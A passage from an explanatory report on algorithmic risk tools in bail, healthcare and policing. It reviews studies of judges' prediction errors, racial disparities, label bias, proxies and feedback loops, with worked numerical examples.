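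A model trained to copy judges' decisions can predict better than the judges themselves. It learns how they usually respond to a given set of facts, including their mistaken emphasis on the charge. It does not reproduce whatever makes them depart from their usual practice in a particular case, such as tiredness, a defendant's manner or a useful fact missing from the data. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the model drops both U, the judge's extra information, and ε, the noise. If U helped more than ε hurt, the judges would predict better than the model. The model predicted better, so on balance the judges' departures from usual practice made their predictions worse.

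Those departures may not all be careless. Like the Texas magistrates whom Manchanda and colleagues studied, New York's judges presumably had reasons that do not appear in the data. The second model's result means only that these reasons did not, on average, help the judges predict who would miss court. A judge who jails a man because he has hurt a child may not be trying to predict whether the man will miss court.

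### Goals that the algorithm leaves out

Judges may care about violent crime or racial inequality, so an algorithm that predicts only missed court dates could look better than them because it pursues one goal while they pursue several. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes and found that every category of crime would have fallen, including violent crime. This answers the objection for goals the data can measure, but not for a judge who releases a risky defendant to keep his children out of care.

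The judges' apparent overreaction to the charge could have a similar explanation. If a judge thinks it is worse for an accused robber to flee than for an accused fare dodger, she may reasonably jail the accused robber at a lower risk of flight. Researchers can't call her decision a mistake unless they can tell mistaken predictions from unusual priorities.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test for this, and he and Ludwig, one of the authors of the 2018 study, applied it to the New York records. The test divides what a judge might know about a case into three parts:

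- X_I, recorded facts that may affect both her prediction and how much she minds a wrong decision, such as the defendant's age;
- X_E, recorded facts that may affect only her prediction;
- V, anything else she learns that the data lack, which again may affect only her prediction.

A judge with accurate predictions jails a defendant when his risk of missing court exceeds some cut-off. She can choose any cut-off and vary it with X_I, for example to be more lenient with the young, but she must apply the same cut-off to everyone who shares the same X_I. Within such a group, average risk must then be at or below the cut-off among the people she releases and at or above it among the people she jails.

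To see how a judge can fail the test, suppose defendants of the same race and age group are sorted into ten bands by predicted risk. In the safest band, the most lenient judges release 95 of every 100 people, and 5 of those 95 miss court. Even if all 5 people they jailed would also have missed court, the total would be at most 10 of every 100. A stricter judge releases 80 of every 100 people in this band, and 4 of them miss court. At most 6 of the 20 she jailed would therefore have missed court, a rate of 30%. If 45% of the people she released from the riskiest band missed court, her decisions are inconsistent, whatever she learned in the courtroom, because her cut-off would have to be both no higher than 30% and no lower than 45%.

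Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 busiest judges, who each heard at least 5,000 cases and together heard 243,118. At least five of the 25 failed. They treated defendants with low and high predicted risk too much alike. A judge who focuses on the charge and neglects the rest of the record could produce this pattern. The result held under several assumptions about what X_I contains, including one that let judges set different cut-offs for felonies and lesser charges. For the judges who failed, a statistical rule would have done at least as well as their own decisions across a range of views about how to weigh detention against missed court dates.

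Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes Rambachan as saying that at least 32% of judges fail the test. Both figures are lower bounds that depend on the assumptions behind them, so neither is an estimate of how many judges predict badly. A judge can predict poorly and still pass, because a judge fails only if no permitted set of priorities and no private information could justify their decisions.

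The test can also wrongly fail judges, because it assumes that unrecorded facts affect only their predictions. For example, unmarried defendants might miss court more often, but a judge might also think jailing them is especially harmful, perhaps because they are raising children alone. She would then knowingly release people at high risk of missing court, and the test could count those releases as prediction errors. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore describe their finding as a joint one about the judges' predictions and the test's assumptions.

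The re-analysis does not test for racial discrimination. In every version but one, the researchers let judges apply a different cut-off to each race, because they wanted to isolate errors of prediction. A judge who deliberately held black defendants to a harsher standard, but ranked the people within each race correctly, would not be counted as making an error. The re-analysis supports the claim that some New York judges misjudged risk from the case file, but it does not show how much of the racial gap comes from those errors.

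Its results are also more modest than the original simulation's. Replacing every judge with the algorithm produced a large average gain in the simulation, but Rambachan and Ludwig found clear errors by a minority of the judges they studied. Most of a tool's benefit might therefore come from the cases of judges who predict badly. Both studies also assume that judges always follow the algorithm's recommendation, but real judges have the final say and often depart from it. New York changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so results from 2008 to 2013 may not describe its courts now.

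### A points table for the same city

Courts are more likely to adopt a points table than boosted trees. Picard and colleagues at the Center for Court Innovation, a court-reform non-profit, built a points table for research and applied it to more than 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015. It uses criminal history, the current charge, age and sex to predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years. Scores run from 0 to 43 and fall into five risk groups. Its AUC was 0.745 overall and between 0.719 and 0.735 within each racial group, so it ranked people about equally well whatever their race.

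The 21-year-old shoplifter from the start of this report would have at least 24 points, 14 of them for being young and male. The highest-risk group begins at 20 points, and 72% of defendants in that group had a new arrest within two years.

Picard and colleagues compared the judges' actual decisions with several rules a court could base on the tool or the charge. "Serious charge" here means a violent felony or domestic violence.

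| Who goes to jail | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those whom judges detained in 2015 | 31% | 25% | 22% |
| Everyone in the two highest risk groups | 37% | 29% | 18% |
| Everyone in the highest risk group | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Everyone with a serious charge | 21% | 19% | 15% |
| Those with a serious charge who are also in the two highest risk groups | 13% | 14% | 13% |

Under the judges, the gap between black and white defendants' detention rates was 9 percentage points. Jailing everyone in the two highest risk groups would raise it to 19 points. Jailing only the highest risk group would reduce detention for all three racial groups but widen the gap to 12 points, with black defendants more than twice as likely as white defendants to be in jail. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Study finds algorithms used appropriately can reduce racial disparities* also describes this combination of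 fewer people in jail and a wider racial disparity.

The gap widens because the tool ranks people by their chance of rearrest, and police rearrested 43% of the black defendants within two years but 26% of the white ones. A rule based on that risk alone therefore detains a larger share of black defendants. The judges were not ranking people by their chance of rearrest, and the law prohibited them from doing so.

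Fewer black defendants would nevertheless go to jail needlessly. Among those who had no new arrest, judges had detained 21%, while the rule that jails only the highest risk group would detain 10%. The rate for white defendants would fall to 3%, from 15% according to the study's chart or 17% according to its text. The rate for black defendants would therefore roughly halve, but it would be a larger multiple of the white rate than it was under judges. Whether that counts as less discrimination depends on whether one compares black defendants' treatment under the rule with their treatment by judges or with the treatment of white defendants.

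Picard and colleagues prefer the rule in the last row. It releases nearly everyone with a lesser charge, including the shoplifter, and uses the risk score only for serious cases. By their figures, it would halve detention and almost close the racial gap. They conclude that courts should keep risk assessment but limit the cases in which it can lead to jail.

But their figures for this rule are hard to reconcile with the others. Only 15% of white defendants had a serious charge, and 18% were in the two highest risk groups. For 13% to meet both conditions, almost nine in ten white defendants with a serious charge would have to be in those groups. The tool gives no points for violence, so there is no obvious reason to expect so much overlap. If charge and risk were unrelated, about 3% of white, 6% of Hispanic and 8% of black defendants would meet both conditions.

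The false positive rate raises the same doubt. It is 16% for this rule in the study's chart, higher than the 13% of all defendants whom the rule would detain. That can happen only if the detained people were less likely than average to be rearrested, but the rule is supposed to select them from the riskiest groups. The analysis may have accidentally counted people with serious charges who were outside those groups. Under the same assumption that charge and risk are unrelated, this error would give detention rates of about 13%, 13% and 12%, very close to the published ones. Picard and colleagues mention no such error, and only the underlying data could confirm it.

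If that is what happened, the preferred rule would detain even fewer people than the study reports, and the gap between black and white defendants would be about 5 points instead of 9. But black defendants would be almost three times as likely as white defendants to be in jail. The row for serious charges alone avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the risk score. Its gap is 6 points, which suggests that limiting jail to serious charges narrows the difference but doesn't remove it.

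## Judges and algorithms put to the same test

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, developed a test for discrimination by New York City's judges, and they also applied it to algorithms trained on the city's records. The test compares release rates for white and black defendants who would behave the same way if released. Any gap between those rates is an unwarranted disparity. Detention rates alone cannot show whether the judges discriminate more than an algorithm would, because they also depend on how many people in each group would miss court or get arrested again.

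### The formula

The test sorts defendants into two kinds: those who would stay out of trouble if released and those who would miss court or face a new arrest, which the researchers call pretrial misconduct. It measures the racial gap within each kind and then averages the two gaps:

Δ = Δ₀ × (1 − μ) + Δ₁ × μ

Δ₀ is the white release rate minus the black release rate among defendants who would behave. Δ₁ is the same difference among those who would misbehave, and μ is the share of all defendants who would misbehave. If Δ is positive, white defendants are released more often than black defendants who would behave the same way.

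In this invented case, the two groups are the same size.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Share who would misbehave | 30% | 40% |
| Release rate among those who would behave | 85% | 83% |
| Release rate among those who would misbehave | 65% | 62% |
| Overall release rate | 79.0% | 74.6% |

Judges release 85% of the white defendants who would not misbehave and 65% of those who would. For black defendants, the rates are 83% and 62%. Since 30% of white defendants and 40% of black defendants would misbehave, the overall release rates are 79% and 74.6%, a raw gap of 4.4 percentage points. The unwarranted disparity is the average of the 2-point gap among defendants who would not misbehave and the 3-point gap among those who would, weighted by each group's share of all defendants. The share who would misbehave, μ, is 35%, so the disparity is 2 × 0.65 + 3 × 0.35, or about 2.4 points. The other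 2 points arise because a larger share of black defendants would misbehave, and judges release such people less often.

The formula counts an unwarranted gap whatever its cause. A judge who applies one rule to everyone's criminal record can still produce such a gap if black defendants have longer records than white defendants who would behave the same way. The researchers therefore do not adjust for criminal history or the current charge, although many studies of racial gaps do. Their measure follows the legal idea of disparate impact and is broader than the earlier test in Miami and Philadelphia, which could detect dislike and exaggerated stereotypes but not accurate statistical discrimination.

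### Finding the missing misconduct rates

Court records show how many defendants of each race a judge released and how many of those misbehaved, but nobody can observe which jailed defendants would have misbehaved. To work out the judge's release rates for defendants who would misbehave and those who would not, researchers need one more number for each race: its average risk, or the share of all defendants who would misbehave if released. In the invented case, the judge releases 79 of every 100 white defendants, and on average 19.5 of them misbehave and 59.5 do not. If 30 of the 100 would misbehave, she releases 19.5 of those 30, or 65%, and 59.5 of the other 70, or 85%.

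The researchers could not observe that number directly because no New York judge releases everyone. They therefore compared judges who saw similar defendants, as in the earlier studies. For each race, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. If 25% of released white defendants misbehave under judges who release 80%, and 27.5% do under judges who release 90%, a straight line through those points reaches 30% at full release.

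The extended part of the line is an estimate about people whom even lenient judges jailed. The researchers tested the method on a misconduct rate predicted from recorded facts, because they could calculate that rate for jailed defendants too. The extended lines came close to the true averages of the predicted rate.

### Results for New York's judges

The study covers 595,186 cases before 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73% of defendants. The estimated average risk was 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for black defendants. Hispanic defendants were counted in one group or the other.

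Within the same courts and periods, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than black defendants. The unwarranted part of this gap was 4.2 points, or 62%. Two other methods of extrapolation put it at 5.4 points, or 79%, so the usual figure of "about two-thirds" is conservative. Judges would have had to release roughly 2,600 more black defendants a year to close the gap.

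The finding of an unwarranted disparity does not depend on a precise estimate of risk. With white risk at 34.6%, black risk would have to be 51.6% for the disparity to disappear. However, in the most demanding checks, which let each judge's behaviour change over time, the estimates of the disparity were similar but too imprecise to rule out zero.

Arnold and colleagues estimate that 87% of the judges released white defendants more often than equally risky black defendants. Judges with a large disparity in their earlier cases tended to have one in their later cases too. Newly appointed judges had smaller disparities, whereas results from Miami suggested that experience reduces bias.

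Because the disparities persist, a court could use past cases to identify the judges with the largest ones. In a simulation, setting separate release quotas by race for the worst fifth of judges reduced the average disparity by 36%. Such quotas might not be lawful, but the result shows that outsiders can audit human decisions as well as algorithms if there are enough cases and they are assigned to judges almost at random.

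### Racial bias and statistical discrimination

To separate the causes, the researchers fitted a version of the signal model of statistical discrimination to the data. In the model, judges could differ in their cut-offs for release and in how accurately they assessed defendants of each race.

The model's estimates show racial bias in judges' decisions. White defendants at the margin of release had an estimated misconduct rate of 65.1%, compared with 57.6% for black defendants, so judges accepted more risk from white defendants. The difference is only just statistically significant. The bias could come from dislike or from exaggerated stereotypes, which have the same effect in this model.

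The model's estimates also imply two kinds of statistical discrimination with opposite effects. Black defendants had a higher average risk, which made judges less willing to release them. But judges also had less precise signals about black defendants, which raised the release rate for this group. A judge with an imprecise signal about a black defendant relies on the group's average risk, about 44% in this model. That is below her cut-off of about 58%, so she releases him.

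In a simulation, giving judges equally precise signals about both races, while leaving their bias in place, raised the unwarranted disparity from 4.7 to 9.5 points. The judges became better at identifying risky black defendants and jailed more of them. Removing only the racial bias reversed the disparity, favoring black defendants by 0.6 to 4.2 points, depending on which group's release rate changed. Removing both the bias and the difference in signal precision left a disparity of 3.9 to 6.2 points against black defendants, caused entirely by the difference in average risk.

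These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that better prediction may not reduce discrimination. Where judges release most people, relying on the group average can help a defendant.

### Results for algorithms

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, trained boosted decision trees on the released defendants in the same data, following the method of Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. They left race, ethnicity and sex out of the inputs and set the cut-off so that the algorithm would release 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges. They also tested a simple regression with inputs modelled on those of the PSA.

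| Who decides | Release rate | Gap between white and black release rates | Unwarranted part | Unwarranted share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 73% | 6.8 points | 4.2 points | 62% |
| Boosted trees | 73% | 10.4 points | 7.9 points | 76% |
| Simple regression | 73% | 9.1 points | 6.7 points | 74% |

The abstract of Arnold and colleagues' 2020 working paper gives the share for the boosted trees as 77%. The shares are a poor basis for comparison because each is a share of a different gap. A judge with a gap of 2 points, all of it unwarranted, would have a share of 100%, while one with a gap of 20 points, half of it unwarranted, would have a share of 50% but an unwarranted disparity five times as large. In percentage points, the boosted trees' unwarranted disparity is almost twice the judges'. It is also larger under the other two ways of extending the line, at 8.0 or 8.6 points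 compared with 5.4 for the judges.

On this measure, both algorithms would have discriminated more than the judges if the city had released the same number of people. This is strong evidence against the idea that leaving race out of a formula makes it fairer than a judge.

The average combines two kinds of defendant, and the figures for them differ greatly. The release rates below are rough calculations from the studies' published estimates. Unlike the judges' headline figures, they are not adjusted for court and period.

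| | Judges: white | Judges: black | Boosted trees: white | Boosted trees: black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would behave | 86% | 82% | 85% | 83% |
| Would misbehave | 59% | 53% | 65% | 49% |

The algorithm's racial disparity is larger than the judges' because, among defendants who would misbehave if released, it would release a much larger share of white defendants than of black defendants. Among defendants who would behave, its racial gap is about 2 or 3 percentage points, which Arnold and colleagues could not distinguish from zero, and a black defendant has about the same chance of release as under the judges. Someone who mainly objects to jailing harmless people because of their race would therefore have little reason to prefer either, while someone who thinks equally risky people should get equal leniency would prefer the judges.

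The same estimates suggest a smaller gain in accuracy than in the earlier New York simulation. Between 26% and 30% of the people the algorithm released would misbehave by these estimates, depending on how the line is extended, compared with 30% under the judges. The two results are not strictly comparable because this algorithm predicted new arrests as well as missed court dates.

The unwarranted disparity shrinks as the algorithm releases more people, although it remains statistically significant until the algorithm releases nearly everyone. A city that used better predictions to release more people would therefore have a smaller disparity than one that used them to detain as many people as before.

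### Removing the disparity from a formula

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, show how to trace a formula's racial gap to each of its inputs when the score is a weighted sum:

gap in scores = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γ_Kβ_K

Γ is the difference in an input between black and white defendants who would behave the same way, and β is the weight the formula gives that input. Suppose that, among defendants who would behave the same way, black defendants are 8 percentage points more likely than white defendants to have a felony conviction, and the formula adds 10 points of risk for a conviction. That input then raises black defendants' scores by an average of 0.8 points relative to white defendants' scores.

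In the New York data, a conventional formula with 12 inputs scored black defendants 2.5 points (8%) higher than white defendants who would behave the same way. Nearly all the inputs contributed to the gap. Its size also depended on the outcome being predicted. In an earlier draft, Arnold and colleagues found a gap of 1.1 points for a formula that predicted only missed court dates and 2.4 points for one that predicted only rearrests.

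Their remedy is to subtract Γ from each black defendant's value for that input before fitting the formula. In the felony example, a black defendant with a conviction would count as 0.92 instead of 1, and one without would count as −0.08 instead of 0. Once every input is adjusted this way, no set of weights can produce an average racial gap in scores among people who would behave alike. Some disparity can still appear when a court uses a cut-off to turn the scores into decisions, though the researchers found that it was modest.

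The adjusted formula was more accurate than the conventional one. Its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, was 12.1% lower. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", but the comparison combines two changes. The conventional formula was trained only on released defendants, while the new one also used the estimates for people whom judges had jailed. That correction alone reduced the error by about 12.5%. Removing the racial gap then made the formula slightly less accurate in New York, raising the error by around half of one percent.

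The adjustment's legal risk may matter more than the lost accuracy. It uses each defendant's race, so two people with identical records but different races would get different scores, and a court might call that disparate treatment. Another version of the method, with similar accuracy, leaves the inputs unchanged and chooses weights so that their contributions to the gap cancel out. Designers need data on race to choose those weights, but a court could score a defendant without knowing his race. Either version would still fail some definitions of fairness, since a formula generally cannot satisfy them all.

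### The test's reliance on recorded misconduct

The test treats defendants as equally risky if their records would be the same after release. Records of missed court dates are fairly reliable, but unequal policing can distort arrest records, as in the Miami and Philadelphia study. If it does, the test would overstate black defendants' risk and treat part of the unwarranted disparity as justified.

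In the invented case, black defendants' recorded risk is 10 points higher than white defendants'. If policing explained that whole difference, the two groups would have the same true risk, and all of the raw gap of 4.4 points would be unwarranted. Under the same extreme assumption, the unwarranted disparity in New York would be 6.8 points for the judges and 10.4 for the boosted trees, so the algorithm would still do worse. Arnold and colleagues therefore suggest that their estimate for judges may be a lower bound. They found a similar disparity when they counted only missed court dates, which suggests that biased arrests do not explain the result for judges.

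The adjusted formula has the same weakness. It gives equal average scores to people whose recorded behaviour would be the same. If police are quicker to arrest a black defendant than a white defendant who behaves the same way, the black defendant would still get a higher score.

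## How past discrimination gets into a prediction

People choose the recorded outcome a model predicts, the facts it may use and the cases it trains on. Kleinberg and colleagues call these choices the "Achilles' heel" of algorithms, and past discrimination can enter through any of them.

### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

A bail judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but no database lists everyone who has committed one. Developers therefore usually train their tools on arrests. Mayson notes in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that American police made arrests for only 45.6% of the violent offences and 17.6% of the property offences in national figures for 2017. Those figures leave out the many offences that victims never report.

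Crimes missing from the records distort a comparison between groups only when they are missing more often for one group than for the other. This distortion is called label bias. Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two groups commit a crime. Police catch 30% of the offenders in group A but 45% of those in group B, because officers stop members of group B more readily. The recorded rearrest rates will be 6% and 9%. A model that predicts rearrest accurately will then rate group B as one and a half times as risky as group A, although both groups offend at the same rate. More data would make the estimate of this wrong ratio more precise without correcting it.

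A calibration check would miss the error, because it compares scores with arrests. If 9% of the defendants with a score of 9% are rearrested in each group, the tool passes. But at those detection rates, 30% of these defendants in group A have committed a crime, compared with 20% in group B.

Recorded rates of 6% and 9% could also mean that 20% of group A and 30% of group B offend, and that police catch 30% of offenders in both groups. Arrest records alone can't show which explanation is right. Mayson complains that each side in the debate tends to assume one of them. The answer is disputed for many crimes, but it is fairly clear for marijuana, since black and white Americans use it at similar rates and police have arrested black users far more often.

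The amount of label bias therefore depends on which outcome a developer picks.

| Outcome | Who creates the record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest | Police, often with wide discretion | Most exposed to unequal policing |
| Rearrest for violence | Police, often after a victim's report | Rarer, so harder to predict, and "violent" needs a definition |
| Missed court date | The court | Mixes people who flee with people who forget or cannot come |

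The size of a racial gap in arrests does not show how much of it comes from policing. Mayson calculated that the black arrest rate for murder and robbery in 2017 was about seven times the white rate. Yet the researchers Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp consider arrests for violence a sound measure of violent offending. Mayson takes no position on whether they are right. Missed court dates depend much less on the police, which may help explain why the New York formula that predicted them had a smaller racial gap. But a court may record a missed date the same way whether the defendant left the state or, like the man in Harris County, was in custody elsewhere.

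### An algorithm that mistook cost for illness

The clearest case of label bias comes from medicine. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial tool that helps hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as support from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. The hospital they studied automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

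The tool did not use race. It predicted what each patient would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both races. In the top 5% of scores, black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But black patients at the cut-off for automatic selection had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score.

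The health system spends on average $1,801 less a year on a black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. It spends less on surgery and specialists for black patients but more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudice. Whatever the reasons, a model that uses cost to measure illness will underestimate how ill black patients are, even if it predicts cost correctly.

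The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients and the same inputs, changing only the outcome.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

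A hospital manager could have defended choosing any of these outcomes, and the models differ only modestly in how well they find expensive or sick patients. But the black share of the group selected for help nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The paper's often-quoted rise in the black share of the top 3%, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation, not from the new index. In the simulation, the researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin.

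Doctors who saw the scores corrected little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. Picking patients at random from the same score bands would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault because they had the tool's inputs, outcome and scores, and because the hospital had diagnoses and blood tests to compare with the bills. Courts have no comparable measure of who has committed crimes. The closest is surveys in which people report their own offences. Mayson cites one study of young people in three cities that found large racial differences in police contact after accounting for the offences they reported. But such answers are not in a defendant's file, so a developer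 cannot simply train a bail tool on them.

### Why deleting race does not remove it

The hospital tool had no information about race and was still biased, because the outcome it predicted was distorted. A model can also infer race from its inputs. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender whose model learns that customers of certain shops and banks, or residents of certain districts, default more often. Because of segregation and unequal wealth, all of these facts correlate with race.

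A single proxy can reproduce part of the gap between the two groups in the policing example. Suppose the groups are the same size and a model sees only whether a defendant lives in the north or south of the city. Four-fifths of group B and one-fifth of group A live in the north. In both areas, police rearrest 6% of group A and 9% of group B. The model will learn a rate of 8.4% for the north and 6.6% for the south. The average score will then be about 8% in group B and 7% in group A, so this one crude input reproduces about a third of the original 3-point gap. If several inputs together let the model place 95% of people in the right group, the gap would be 2.4 points.

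The proxy also creates errors within each group. A member of group A who lives in the north gets a higher score because of how police treat their neighbours.

In this example, a developer could delete the address without losing useful information, because it predicts rearrest only by revealing the group. Most real inputs are harder to judge. A long criminal record may predict rearrest among people of the same race while also reflecting how often police stopped them. Deleting it removes both kinds of information. According to Mayson, Pennsylvania's sentencing commission dropped past arrests from its tool because their predictive value differed so much between black and white people. It used convictions instead and accepted a less accurate model.

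### Biased arrests and race-blind courts

Convictions, like arrests, can carry police discrimination into a prediction, even though a court has to approve them. Suppose police charge black suspects twice as often as white suspects for the same conduct, and courts convict half of those charged in each group. Black suspects will then be convicted twice as often for that conduct, even if nobody in the courtroom knows their race.

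Lu and Mungan (2026), in *Contagious Discrimination*, add a less obvious route through plea bargaining. In their model, a person lives through two periods. Police charge her with probability p in each, and a trial would convict her with probability q. A conviction carries a penalty, z, and a stigma that costs her s in that period and in any later one. The prosecutor offers the harshest sentence she would accept instead of a trial, which in the first period is

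offer = qz − (1 − q)s − (1 − q)(1 − pq)s

The first term is the sentence she can expect from a trial. The second is a discount for the chance that an acquittal would spare her the stigma now, and the third is a discount for the benefit of a clean record later. The last discount shrinks as p rises, because someone who expects the police to charge her again soon has less reason to fight for a clean record she may lose anyway.

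Suppose the penalty is 36 months in prison, the stigma is as bad as 12 months in prison, and half of trials end in conviction. A white suspect with a 20% chance of a charge in each period would accept 6.6 months. A black suspect with a 40% chance would accept 7.2 months. The prosecutor and the judge treat them alike in every other respect.

The formula implies that this effect is fairly small, because the difference between the offers can never exceed a quarter of s multiplied by the difference in p. Lu and Mungan present no data, and their model assumes that bargaining reveals how much a defendant is willing to accept. But if a prosecutor made everyone the same offer, defendants who expected more charges would accept it more often and still end up with more convictions. The mechanism requires only a belief that the police discriminate, even a mistaken one. And if officers decide whom to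 arrest partly based on who is likely to be convicted, the extra convictions will lead to more arrests.

Biased policing still affects a points table that counts convictions, though perhaps less than it affects one that counts arrests.

### Who is in the training data

A model may predict poorly for a group with few members in its training data. A different problem arises when biased officials decide whose outcomes enter the data. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth showed in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom* (2020) that a model trained on such data can favour the group the officials mistreated.

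Suppose police stop 100 white and 100 black drivers whose recorded details are identical. In each group, 20 drivers seem very suspicious to the officer and 8 of them carry drugs. Another 30 seem slightly suspicious and 3 of them carry drugs. The other 50 seem harmless and 1 of them carries drugs. A prejudiced officer searches only the very suspicious white drivers but searches every black driver who seems suspicious at all.

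| | White drivers | Black drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying drugs | 12 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Searched | 20 | 50 |
| Found with drugs | 8 | 11 |
| Rate among those searched | 40% | 22% |
| Rate if everyone not searched counts as innocent | 8% | 11% |

The same prejudiced searches lead to opposite errors, depending on how the developer handles the drivers nobody searched. A model that learns only from the searches, and can see race or a good proxy for it, will rate black drivers as the safer group, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. If the model instead learns from all 200 drivers and treats the unsearched ones as innocent, it will rate black drivers as riskier.

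Bail tools combine both situations. Their developers leave defendants whom judges jailed out of the data, which could produce a reversal if judges held black defendants to a harsher standard. But developers also count a released defendant as law-abiding unless police arrest him, which passes any bias in policing on to the tool. The reversal depends on officials' hunches being better than chance. If the officer in the example had picked drivers at random, the rate among those searched would have been about the same for both races. In Miami and Philadelphia, judges seemed to do poorly at ranking black defendants by risk, so any reversal there may have been weak.

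#### Feedback from policing

Predictions can also change the data that developers use to train the next version of a model. Some police departments use software to forecast where crime will happen, then send patrols there. The patrols find offences, which go into the records and raise the forecast for the same places.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug crime, but past patrols recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. If the police department divides its patrols 60 to 40, and officers find offences in proportion to the time they spend looking, the records will stay at 60 to 40 even though the districts have equal crime. If it sends every patrol to the district predicted to have more crime, the other will soon appear to have no drug crime.

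In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial forecasting product, on real records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. For comparison, they used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. Drug use appeared to be spread across the city and about equally common among black and white residents. But the algorithm would have directed patrols at black residents about twice as often as at white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its forecasts of crime in those places rose further.

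*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler, reports a more reassuring result from a field trial in Los Angeles. Officers received patrol maps made by an algorithm on some days and by human crime analysts on others, in random order. The racial and ethnic make-up of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days. Brantingham and Mohler helped to found PredPol, so they had an interest in the result, but random assignment makes the comparison credible.

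The two studies are compatible. The Los Angeles forecasts covered burglary and car crime, which victims often report whether or not a patrol is nearby. Police mostly learn of drug offences by looking for them, so drug records depend much more on where officers go. The Los Angeles trial also compared the software with analysts who used police records too. It suggests that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, but both could still have been biased. Oakland's police never followed the simulated forecasts, so that study demonstrates a danger but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

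### Whether the fault lies in prediction itself

Mayson argues that the fault critics find in algorithms is common to all prediction. Any forecast assumes that the future will resemble the past, so she compares prediction to a mirror. If police arrested black people more often in the past, an accurate forecast of arrests will be higher for black people. A judge who relies on experience is also predicting from that past, but with a cloudier mirror. Replacing the algorithm with a judge makes the inequality harder to see but does not remove it.

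She is also sceptical of forcing a model to make equal predictions across races. In one study she discusses, Richard Berk adjusted juvenile records so that a model would forecast violent rearrest equally often for black and white juveniles. The model then missed 92% of the violent rearrests of white juveniles and 98% of those of black juveniles. She argues that black victims would be harmed more by those misses, since most violence occurs between people of the same race.

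She proposes predicting only serious crime, and only where the records represent it fairly. In those cases, she thinks the state should try to respond to a high score with support. If the records don't represent serious crime fairly, she thinks courts should not use predicted risk to justify locking anyone up.

Mayson argues convincingly that judges and tools draw on the same unequal past, but she also expects their predictions to be equally unequal. The New York results contradict this, since the boosted trees had a much larger unwarranted disparity than the judges. A judge who predicts arrests badly, or who cares about other things, may reproduce less of the inequality in arrest records than a model that predicts arrests well. But the judge may also add prejudice, as in Miami. Researchers have to measure which effect is larger in each court.

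Bias reversal is another exception, because a prejudiced past then produces a model that errs in the opposite direction. The hospital tool complicates the argument differently, since the same unequal past produced very different selections depending on which outcome the developers chose. This fits Mayson's view that the choice of outcome matters most, but it also means that redesigning a model can help a great deal when a better measure exists. Her proposal for support could also fail because of label bias, which kept black patients from getting the help that a high score from the hospital tool brought.

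### Models that see race

Giving a model information about race can sometimes reduce discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for black students. Suppose a black applicant with a letter rated 7 out of 10 tends to do as well at college as a white applicant with an 8. Without data on race, a model has to treat every 7 alike, so it underrates the black applicant. If race is included, the model can learn the difference from past students' grades and correct for it.

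Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, makes the same point about criminal records. Police there arrested black men so often for trivial things that one could infer little about a black man from three past arrests, whereas the same record was a bad sign in a white man. At the detection rates used earlier, three arrests would suggest about ten offences by someone in group A but about seven by someone in group B. Some developers have found such differences in practice. Berk and one of the PSA's developers, Marie VanNostrand, each reported that past misdemeanor convictions were less predictive of later serious arrests for people of colour.

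The correction works only if the outcome is less distorted than the input. College grades can reveal bias in letters if professors grade fairly. Arrests for serious crimes may reveal bias in arrests for minor ones. But if a model predicts any arrest, and police keep catching group B more often, three past arrests will predict about as many future arrests in either group, so the model won't correct the bias. It may instead do harm, because it can now learn the recorded rates of 6% and 9% directly and reproduce the gap without a proxy.

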